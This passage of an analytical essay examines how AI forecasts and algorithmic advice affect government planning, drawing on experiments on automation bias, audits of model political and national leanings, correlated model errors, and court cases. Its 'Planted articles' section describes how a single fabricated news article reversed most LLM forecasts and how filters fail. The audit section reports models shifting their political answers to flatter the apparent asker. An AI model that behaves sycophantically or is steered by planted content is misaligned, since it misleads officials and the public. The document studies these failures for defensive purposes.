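Those participants were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they no longer found selective use of advice. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to avoid using advice selectively, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

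In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers using a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who use advice this way will reject some bad advice, but also good advice that would have corrected a mistake. In planning, a reviewer may agree with a forecast only because both rest on the same assumption, such as the constant fertility that Chinese officials and demographers took for granted.

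Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions in child-protection offices. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If planners behave the same way, they will question a forecast that a town will triple in size but not one that is 15% too high, the kind of error a consistent bias produces.

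These workers can still be a useful check. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines a period when a technical fault gave American child-welfare staff some wrongly calculated scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family and had presumably seen many similar cases. In a randomised trial of another such tool, workers who could see the scores became less likely to investigate the families it rated as high-risk, yet there were signs of fewer repeat allegations and smaller racial disparities. Perhaps the workers concentrated on what the score missed. In both cases the workers and the system had different information, whereas thirty-two AI advisers and a minister reading their summary may all have the same information.

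### When a number changes what people care about

A forecast could still change how much weight a reviewer gives to a risk, even if the reviewer detects every error in the forecast. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) separated estimating a risk from deciding how much it should matter, two steps that officials normally take together. They recruited 2,140 members of the American public online. Some decided whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial, and others decided whether to approve a government home improvement loan. Half of each group saw a risk score from a simple machine-learning model, which gave a probability but no recommendation.

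Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants only estimate risks and the rest only make decisions, because asking the same person to do both would have drawn their attention to risk and spoiled the test. They then used the first group's estimates to work out how the second group weighed risk.

The scores made the estimates more accurate. In the loan task, they also lowered the average estimated risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to more loans. Simulations based on the results show what happened instead:

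| Loan applications | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| No risk score | 22.2% |
| If the score had changed only the estimates | 14.9% |
| With the score, including its effect on how people weighed risk | 23.2% |

People who saw a score became more cautious at every level of risk. They rejected applicants with an estimated 30% risk about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for people who saw no score. The extra caution cancelled out the benefit of the better estimates. In the jail task, the score made people more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with high-risk ones. This widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

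The participants didn't notice the effect, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. In the railway case, a minister who reads that the town has a 70% chance of passing 60,000 people might start to treat population as the main question and the lost bus routes as a detail, while sincerely believing that only the facts had changed. This would be false neutrality even if the forecast were perfect. Nobody has tested this effect with planning forecasts, and its direction in a ministry is hard to guess because it differed between the two tasks.

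### How policymakers read evidence

Officials also have their own habits when they read numbers. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with 162 people, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants stated how large an effect they expected a development programme to have and how sure they were. They then saw new results, with a randomly varied effect size and range of uncertainty, and stated their beliefs again.

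The correct adjustment depends on how uncertain each estimate is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate), where k = v₁ ÷ (v₁ + v₂)

Here v₁ is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the old belief, and v₂ is the variance of the evidence. Suppose a minister expects 2,000 railway passengers a day with a standard deviation of 500, and a new forecast is for 4,000. If the forecast also has a standard deviation of 500, k is 0.5 and the minister should now expect 3,000. If its standard deviation is 1,500, k is 0.1 and the minister should expect 2,200.

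Vivalt and Coville found that people pay too little attention to this difference, a bias they call variance neglect. People also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to equally bad news. Their final ranges were 31% narrower than their starting beliefs and the evidence justified. The officials, practitioners and researchers shared these biases about equally, but the officials began with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes. An office with these biases is badly placed to correct rail forecasts, which are usually too high and very uncertain.

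Participants adjusted more sensibly when they saw the number of people studied instead of an equivalent range, or when they saw a fuller description of the range. An AI system could easily produce such displays, but officials would have to ask for them.

Evidence can also change what governments do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with Brazilian municipal officials and found that the officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies. Telling mayors that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. The policy was cheap, came with template letters and gave quick results, advantages that hardly any long-range plan has.

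### Forecasting with a language model's help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) is the best-known test of a deliberately flawed assistant, though its models are now outdated. The 991 participants, who were not officials, answered six forecasting questions. One group could consult an assistant designed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group's assistant was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

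Both assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28% over the control group. Excluding one unusual question from the analysis, the good assistant improved it by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. These results are reassuring about moderately bad advice, but they don't show that people noticed the flaws. The flawed assistant still ran on a strong model, and the control group might have forecast better with a better tool.

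*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) is more recent and much smaller. It studied 78 students and other adults in teams of three, with twelve teams working without AI and fourteen using one of four language models. What participants brought to the task predicted accuracy, but the model's benchmark scores did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used it to check their own guess, and some worked back and forth with it. These styles were not assigned and were correlated with ability, so the results can't show whether teaching an official to work back and forth would help. With three or four teams per model, the study could also have missed a real difference between models.

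Neither experiment measured decisions. Tiwari and colleagues likewise note that their gains from combining forecasts were in accuracy, not in the quality of later decisions. More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. In a bakery trial reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), AI help made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but overall sales fell.

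### The objection that governments ignore forecasts

People who forecast for a living often have the opposite worry, that officials will make too little use of forecasts. Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it, although methods for producing well-calibrated forecasts had existed for years. The reasons include senior people's reluctance to be scored and the difficulty of turning a probability into a decision. An adviser's good average record also means little to a minister facing one large choice. Michael Story, who worked in Downing Street, recalls Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, saying that some of the most useful material was explanations of what was going on rather than forecasts.

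Officials also resist algorithmic advice. Green and Chen review evidence that American judges often overrode risk tools that recommended release, so courts jailed far more people than the tools' supporters had expected. On this view, governments fail to use good forecasts more often than they follow bad ones.

AI weakens some of these obstacles, because ministers can get an answer to their specific question from a language model in seconds, with an explanation. Officials already use such tools widely. In Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*, at least half of British Treasury staff reported that AI saved them an hour or more a week, compared with only 22% at the tax and welfare departments. The Institute for Government expects instant answers to help ministers challenge their officials, but also to give ministers "superficial talking points on any conceivable topic", to which they may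 become overly attached. It also notes that officials increasingly use language models to summarise evidence and suggest a policy, which means they are using the models before there is a proposal to review.

Chatbots' fluent answers can also shift to suit the person asking. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, tested chatbots on policy questions and found that changing details of a prompt, such as the minister's name, sometimes reversed the position the chatbot presented as based on the best evidence. Judging by how the Dutch police behaved, ministers are most likely to trust advice that fits their views.

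The objection applies most to a bare probability from outside government, which ministers can easily leave unread, and less to a forecast with an official role, like the OBR's, or to the first draft of a briefing. A government could therefore ignore its forecasting team and still base its plans on briefings drafted by a language model.

### Keeping a human in charge

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, stated the usual rule at the conference the Harvard Kennedy School hosted in June 2026. She wants to use prediction up to the point of decision, but then wants "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made".

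Ben Green, Chen's co-author, had already argued against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, some legally binding, and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also found that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, because it creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to the human overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption.

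The experiments support Green on one point, that nobody should assume a reviewer will catch errors. The Los Angeles caseworkers had relevant experience but couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Some reviewers can catch errors, though, as the child-welfare staff did when they resisted faulty scores. Those staff had information the system lacked, which suggests that a ministry's reviewers need their own evidence, such as a separate forecast or visits to the town, and time to use it. Helming and Marsh found in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* that many guidelines tell officials to check a chatbot's output without specifying what the check should involve.

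Kayyem's rule also concerns responsibility, which accuracy tests don't measure. Voters can remove a minister but not a model, which is a reason to have a minister decide even if following the model's advice would be slightly more accurate. But Kayyem works in disaster management, where officials learn within days whether they sent enough boats. A minister who approves a railway will probably have left office before anyone learns whether the forecast was right.

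### Minutes in a laboratory, years in a ministry

Green and Chen's participants finished in an average of 19 minutes, and the cadets took about 12. Most people in these experiments worked alone, for small rewards, on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Ministries work in committees, and an official who overrules the system may have to defend the choice to a superior who is evaluated on AI adoption, as in the United Arab Emirates.

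Staff who use a system for years may learn where it fails, or they may check it less and lose the skill to work without it. A half-hour experiment can't show which will happen.

A ministry could measure the share of errors its own reviewers catch, but waiting for natural errors would take too long. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need about 96 errors (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²). If the system is wrong in one recommendation out of fifty, that means reviewing about 4,800 recommendations, and somebody would have to identify the errors independently. The ministry could get a result sooner by planting mistakes in some of the papers, such as an outdated census figure or a missing bus route, and counting how many the reviewers find before it reveals them. This would test only whether reviewers notice mistakes that someone can already recognise.

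## Audits: the values and shared errors inside AI forecasts

A reviewer can catch every factual mistake in a forecast and still miss its value choices. Outsiders can look for these choices with an audit, in which they ask a system many versions of a question and compare the answers. Auditors have tested language models for political and national leanings, for how well they imitate the public, and for errors that models from different companies share.

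### Five choices behind one number

Suppose the growing town's council asks an AI system how many new homes the town needs by 2045. Before the system calculates anything, somebody has to choose the exact question and the outcome to measure. Asking how many homes residents will need leaves out people who work in the town but can't afford to live there. Counting only the number of homes gives a flat that a nurse can rent the same weight as a holiday house.

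The choice of data matters just as much. Forecasters usually estimate future households from the rate at which people formed them in the past. If high prices have kept young adults in their parents' homes for ten years, that rate will be low, and the past shortage will lead the forecast to underestimate how many homes are needed.

The next choice is how much weight to give errors in each direction. Suppose the system's central estimate is 8,000 homes, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Building too few leaves families in crowded or temporary housing, while building too many wastes land and money. If the council thinks a missing home does three times as much harm as an empty one, another home is worth building as long as

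3 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that somebody will need it. This holds until p falls to 25%, so the council should plan for the number of homes that has a 25% chance of being too low.

| Council's view | Chance of a shortage it accepts | Homes to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| A missing home is three times as bad as an empty one | 25% | 9,350 |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | 8,000 |
| An empty home is three times as bad as a missing one | 75% | 6,650 |

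The forecast is identical in all three rows, but the recommendations differ by up to 2,700 homes. A system that reports a single figure has a weighting built in. The usual training methods penalise errors equally in both directions, which gives 8,000 here. The engineers who chose those methods probably did not have housing in mind.

The last choice is the wording. "The town needs 9,350 homes" hides the council's judgement, while "8,000 is the middle estimate, and we are planning for more because we fear a shortage more than empty homes" makes it plain. The wording of the system's input matters too. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of background to their questions, such as that a company's founder had ten years of experience. In the two models they tested this way, a favourable sentence raised the estimated chance of success by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to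 10. Some change is reasonable, since experience is evidence, but the official who writes the background paragraph has a lot of influence over the forecast.

### Why officials under suspicion want numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials whom outsiders distrust turn to numbers. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours, developed strict rules for comparing costs and benefits because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its projects. French state engineers also used calculations, but their elite status let them rely more openly on their own judgement.

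If this argument is right, the ministries that the public trusts least have the strongest reason to buy an AI forecaster. The Corps's opponents could learn its rules and redo its calculations, but a language model gives an equally impersonal answer without following any rule that critics could apply themselves.

### Political and national leanings

Most political audits compare a model's questionnaire answers with those of parties or voters, and most place models left of centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether such results predict how models respond to real proposals. All 66 models scored left of the average of 184 members of parliament on a questionnaire that Swiss election candidates answer. Nine leading models then received the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and had to answer yes or no to each.

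One model refused almost every time. The other eight mostly agreed best with parties of the centre. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's score on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

Two models had a bias that a left–right test would miss. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This bias matters for long-range planning because a plan is nearly always a proposal for change. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of 48 proposals, but some of that agreement could come from memory, since the results of most of these votes were probably in its training data.

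The answers can also depend on who asks and in which language. Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent across Switzerland's four national languages, but Mistral Large was only 50% consistent. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but shifted right when the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican. Their shifts to the right were about eight times as large as their shifts to the left. An audit by civil servants may therefore not reveal the answers the same model would give a minister's political adviser.

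An AI model's values don't necessarily match those of the country where its developer is based. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries on two surveys of values. All twenty models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese participants, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly.

A language model's answers about a government can depend on the language of the question. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that did not concern China. To test whether state media could cause this, the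 researchers gave an open model extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the audit on current models for 38 countries. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its local language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English (a correlation of −0.89).

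A correlation across countries can have other causes, but the training experiment makes state media a likely cause. The problem also affects web searches. According to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), AI systems gave 16.7% of their citations to state-controlled outlets when asked in a country's own language, and 6.0% when asked in English. If a ministry controls the press and asks an AI system in the country's language how well its last plan worked, the system may cite the ministry's own announcements as evidence.

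### Advice on foreign policy

Governments also make long-range plans for defence and alliances. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested models on such questions with the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a set of 400 expert-written scenarios. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. It presents this mainly as a problem with Chinese models, though it also reports that the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. In a follow-up on nuclear crises, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of cases.

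The tests also found that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. An official in London who asked only about Britain would not see this bias, because they would have no advice to other countries for comparison.

These models are mostly two or more years old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The right rate is also unclear, because a firm response sometimes prevents a war. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) describe defining success in foreign policy as partly a political act. They searched 79,954 papers and found only 12 that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy.

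### Simulated publics

Planners who want to know what residents think of a railway could ask a language model to answer as thousands of imaginary residents, each with an age, income and address. Researchers call this silicon sampling. Early results were promising. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real Americans, produced answers that correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those in a national election survey. The method can also imitate individuals when the model has much richer information. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites work in which models given two-hour interviews with real people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again.

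Later tests suggest that the method works best on familiar questions, where it is least needed. The polling firm Verasight built "digital twins" of its respondents. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that the twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the gap is plausible because the web has many polls about Trump and none about new proposals, such as a railway that a government might plan decades from now.

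Errors are also larger for some groups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites an earlier Verasight test with an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups and up to 15 for Black respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore that found the method more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. A simulation could therefore be least accurate for people who already have less influence on planning.

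A simulation may match a real survey's totals on every question and still include people with combinations of views that nobody holds. Suppose half the town wants the railway and the other half would accept a higher local tax, but nobody wants both. If the simulation gives both views to the same half, it matches the survey on each question but shows 50% support for a railway paid for by the tax, when the real figure is zero.

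Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how closely simulated survey respondents match real ones. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and calculated the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one, relative to the typical distance between two samples of real people. All six models they tested on two American surveys left some real respondents without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently at random from the real percentages. That program could not replace a survey because it needs real survey results, but the comparison shows how little the models captured about which opinions go together.

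Simulated respondents still have uses. Gallup, another polling company, sees potential in testing draft questions on them before researchers ask real people, and promises never to present simulated answers as human.

### What ten models are worth

A government can cancel out the bias of one model by consulting several only if the models make different mistakes. A set of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth only k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent models. The same formula reduced the forecasts for 142 towns to about nine independent ones.

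Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The errors (forecast minus outcome) of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people in a crowd. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives 1.18 for three models. The 1.3 figure is the upper limit for any number of models with this correlation.

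However, Spiro's correlation overstates how much bias the models share, because their errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters make unrelated errors of about 20 percentage points in estimating that chance. Both forecasts will usually be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. Measured against the outcome, their errors would correlate at about 0.86 even though the forecasters shared no bias.

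Brier scores give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. On the same questions, the human crowd on Metaculus scored 0.084 and the models scored 0.16 to 0.18. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable luck, subtracting it from the models' errors leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes.

| Average correlation of errors | Three forecasters are worth | Ten are worth | The most any number can be worth |
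|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (people in a crowd) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 (models, with luck removed) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 (models, as measured) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Ten models are therefore worth between one and two independent opinions. Models also share errors on exam questions, which have fixed answers and so no luck in the outcome. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

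Combining models chosen for their differences improves accuracy, but the gains are modest. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team used four of the models. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from that team lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, because each could stand in for the other. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model alone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models picked for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten of its benchmarks, but never more than 4.3 fewer per hundred questions.

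#### When many governments use the same models

Suppose four ministries each rely on a migration forecast that has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that all four are badly wrong is 1 in 160,000. If they come from the same model, it is 1 in 20. A bad error in that model would make the ministries' plans for railways, housing, pensions and power fail in the same years, and officials who had compared their forecasts beforehand would have taken the agreement as evidence that they were right.

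Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause failures like this across allied countries as well as within one government. They add that secrecy makes it hard to know how many states depend on the same few systems. Human experts can also make the same error, as most Chinese demographers did on fertility, but a dissenter such as Guo Zhigang could keep publishing a different figure.

#### Whether the models' bias passes to people

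Shared errors would do more damage if human forecasters adopted them, because people would then be less likely to catch them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, the models had no statistically detectable influence (p = 0.36).

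This is weak reassurance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the human forecasts again from February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus forecasters are also much more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were biased. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects), which suggests that the models learned existing human biases from what people had written. Five subjects provide only weak evidence for this. If the models did learn them this way, officials who ask a model for a second opinion will often get answers that repeat their own assumptions.

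### Planted articles

A language-model forecaster searches the web, so anyone who can publish there can try to change its forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested this on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. For each question, they used one invented news article, written by someone who knew the question but had no access to the forecasting system.

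When the documents a model read included the fake article, it reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed about a third as many decisions. Systems that search more widely were also more likely to find the fake article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, from their published descriptions. Both found the fake article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. On political questions, the article ended up reversing 63% of opposing forecasts in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and 74% in the rebuilt xAI system.

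The attack hardly changes a forecaster's average accuracy, because the extra correct forecasts when the attacker happens to be right roughly offset the extra errors when the attacker is wrong. A ministry could therefore check its supplier's record every year and see nothing unusual.

Filters are a poor defence. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. The two best published defences, used together, protected against a few fake articles but not against sixteen, and they discarded 39% of the real news. Models also give little weight to where an article comes from. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), which used smaller open models, found that forecasts moved by the same amount whether the label on a fake article named Reuters or an obscure blog.

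Governments already have reason to expect attempts to manipulate AI forecasts with false information. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) describes a Moscow-based network that publishes false stories mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reports that researchers found chatbots citing Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Both reports concern chatbots' answers, but planning forecasts may be easier to manipulate because the questions are public for years and a small town has few newspapers to contradict a false story. For example, a landowner beside a proposed station could publish a false report that the local factory will double its workforce.

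An official could catch that particular lie by phoning the factory, and would know to call because the written reasons usually named the invented event. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, they gave it as the basis of the forecast 95% of the time for the system that searched once, and almost 80% of the time inside the two larger systems. This defence works only if somebody reads the reasons and has time to check them. Planners should also keep using official statistics, which are harder to fake than news, although China's hidden births show that officials can corrupt those too.

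### Correcting a model and correcting a minister

Auditors can ask a model the same question ten times with one word changed, which nobody can do with a minister. This is the best argument for preferring a model's biases to a politician's. Cho and Koshiyama used 60 pairs of questions, repeated up to ten times, to measure each model's lean towards good or bad news to within two or three points. Rewording the instructions did not reverse the lean, but warning GPT-5.4 about optimism shrank it, so a correction holds only for instructions like those in the audit. A ministry that knows its system is ten points too optimistic can subtract ten points, which is far easier than persuading a transport minister to halve a passenger forecast.

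The argument holds when there is an agreed standard to measure against. Optimism has one, because the chances of success and failure must add up to 100%. Lee and colleagues review similar tests, such as whether the chance of losing office by April and the chance of losing it later add up correctly. Planners can apply these checks today to a forecast for 2045, because they don't require knowing the outcome. But the checks detect only inconsistency, so a model could pass them while giving chances for the town's growth that are all far too high.

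Political balance has no such standard. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a left-wing and a right-wing example, and counts 3 as balanced. Developers can train a model towards 3, but somebody has to write the two examples, and the midpoint between parties differs between the United States and Switzerland.

The model must also behave in use as it did in the audit. A correction measured in English on last year's version may be wrong when this year's version is asked in Romansh, or when a question plainly comes from a minister's office. Subtracting an average also leaves errors in individual forecasts. GPT-5.4's lean averaged 10 points, with a standard deviation of 7 across scenarios, so some corrected forecasts would still be far off.

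A minister's bias is harder to measure than an AI forecaster's, but the public is more likely to know about it. Ministers belong to parties with published manifestos, so voters can guess that one will favour roads and another railways. Few people outside a ministry would know that its forecaster rejects most proposals for change. An audit can find out whether the system treats a missing home as three times as bad as an empty one. It can't determine whether that weight is right, but the council can then replace it with its own.

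## Court cases and inquiries: whether a forecast can be challenged

A council can replace the value judgements in its forecast with its own, but a resident who disagrees with the council can't. She needs somebody else to make the council think again, which takes five things:

1. She has to know that a forecast was behind the decision.
2. She needs the method and the data, in enough detail for an expert to redo the calculation.
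3. She needs standing, the legal right to object.
4. A body with the authority and competence to judge the forecast has to hear her.
5. That body must be able to stop or change the plan before anybody builds it.

Together these make up contestability in practice. Two of the best-known cases concern forecasts behind national plans, and two concern predictions about individuals.

### A motorway near Birmingham

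The leading English case is *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. It concerned two stretches of motorway, about 30 miles in all, one of which would have cut John Bushell's farm into four pieces. Objections from people like him obliged the minister to hold a local inquiry, which sat for a hundred working days in 1973 and 1974.

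The government's case for the roads depended on its witnesses' forecast that in 1990, without the motorways, existing roads would carry more than twice the traffic they were designed for. The forecasting method, from a 1968 manual known as the Red Book, extended past growth in vehicle registrations along an S-shaped curve, which flattens as car ownership approaches its limit. It also assumed that traffic on country roads would grow at the same rate almost everywhere. The department accepted that forecasts for a single road could be wrong by 10 to 20%.

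The objectors had read the manual and brought experts who criticised it. The inspector heard those experts, but he wouldn't let the objectors cross-examine the department's witnesses about the method, because he regarded it as government policy. He then recommended building the motorways on the basis of the department's forecasts. Before the minister decided in 1976, the department replaced the Red Book with a method that predicted slower growth, and raised its estimate of how much traffic a road could carry. Both changes seemed to help the objectors, but the minister refused to reopen the inquiry. Officials redid the calculations, and the minister concluded that the roads were still necessary.

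The Court of Appeal quashed the decision, and the House of Lords restored it by four votes to one. Lord Diplock reasoned that the department needed a single yardstick to rank road schemes across the country. He thought an inspector at one local inquiry should not choose that yardstick, because the inspector would hear only the evidence that happened to come up there. He also thought that only an expert could usefully judge the method. Lord Edmund-Davies, who dissented, argued that a technical question does not become a policy question just because a department relies on the answer. He thought cross-examination might have given the inspector serious doubts about whether the roads were needed.

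Diplock had a point, because if every inspector chose a forecasting method, roads would go wherever inspectors chose the most generous methods. But his argument assumes that people can challenge the method somewhere else, and Parliament rarely debates how traffic growth is forecast. Another judge, Viscount Dilhorne, pointed to a new standing committee of experts that would review the department's methods. The committee did overturn the assumption that new roads attract no new traffic, but not until 1994.

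Meanwhile, local objectors could do little to challenge the forecasts. Less than three weeks after the judgment, according to Hansard (1980), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister confirmed that inquiries could discuss how national assumptions applied to a road but not the assumptions themselves. Opponents of a ring road near Bristol later asked a judge to intervene, arguing that the minister had ignored induced traffic in the economic case. They lost, and lost again on appeal, according to Estates Gazette's *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, ex parte Nicolson*.

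### Nuclear waste in the United States

The US Supreme Court case *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned a forecast with a much longer horizon. American law requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, had put the effects of producing fuel and disposing of waste into one table for use in every licence. The table assumed that nothing would ever escape from permanent storage of the most dangerous waste. This was a forecast that the country would find a suitable site in underground salt beds and that the site would stay sealed. The Commission had no site yet, and called the evidence that it would find one "tentative but favorable". The boards that decided individual licences could not consider the chance that the forecast was wrong.

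The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the zero left out the chance of failure, though it did not dispute that safe storage was the most likely outcome. If there is a 5% chance of a leak that would do 100 units of harm, the most likely harm is zero, but the expected harm is five units. An appeals court agreed that licensing decisions had to take the uncertainty into account.

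The Supreme Court reversed that decision eight to none. It noted that the table had a limited purpose and overstated other releases of radioactivity, which made the total cautious. It also held that a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The judges checked that the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, but not whether zero was the best figure. An agency could therefore describe its doubts in one document and leave them out of the number that licensing boards used.

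One of the commissioners, Victor Gilinsky, had criticised the table. According to the court's summary, he wanted the Commission to address openly whether it should license any reactors, given the waste problem, rather than "hide an affirmative conclusion to this issue behind a table of numbers". The United States still has no permanent repository for the waste from its power stations.

The group had the documents and the standing to sue, and it won in a lower court, but the final court was unwilling to judge the prediction. The judges had a reason for restraint, since they knew less geology than the Commission. But the same reasoning would protect an AI forecast for 2045 from challenge, because it is also a technical prediction that nobody can yet check.

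### A Dutch fraud model

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a system the Dutch government used to look for possible benefit and tax fraud. It linked official records in up to 17 categories, such as work, housing, debts and taxes, and gave points for suspicious combinations. If a person's points passed a threshold, analysts reviewed the case and could send a risk report to the agencies involved. The ministry could keep the report for two years without telling the person.

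The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the state refused to disclose the indicators and the model because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The state told the judges that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, but they replied that they had no way to check this. They ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and that the law had no binding effect.

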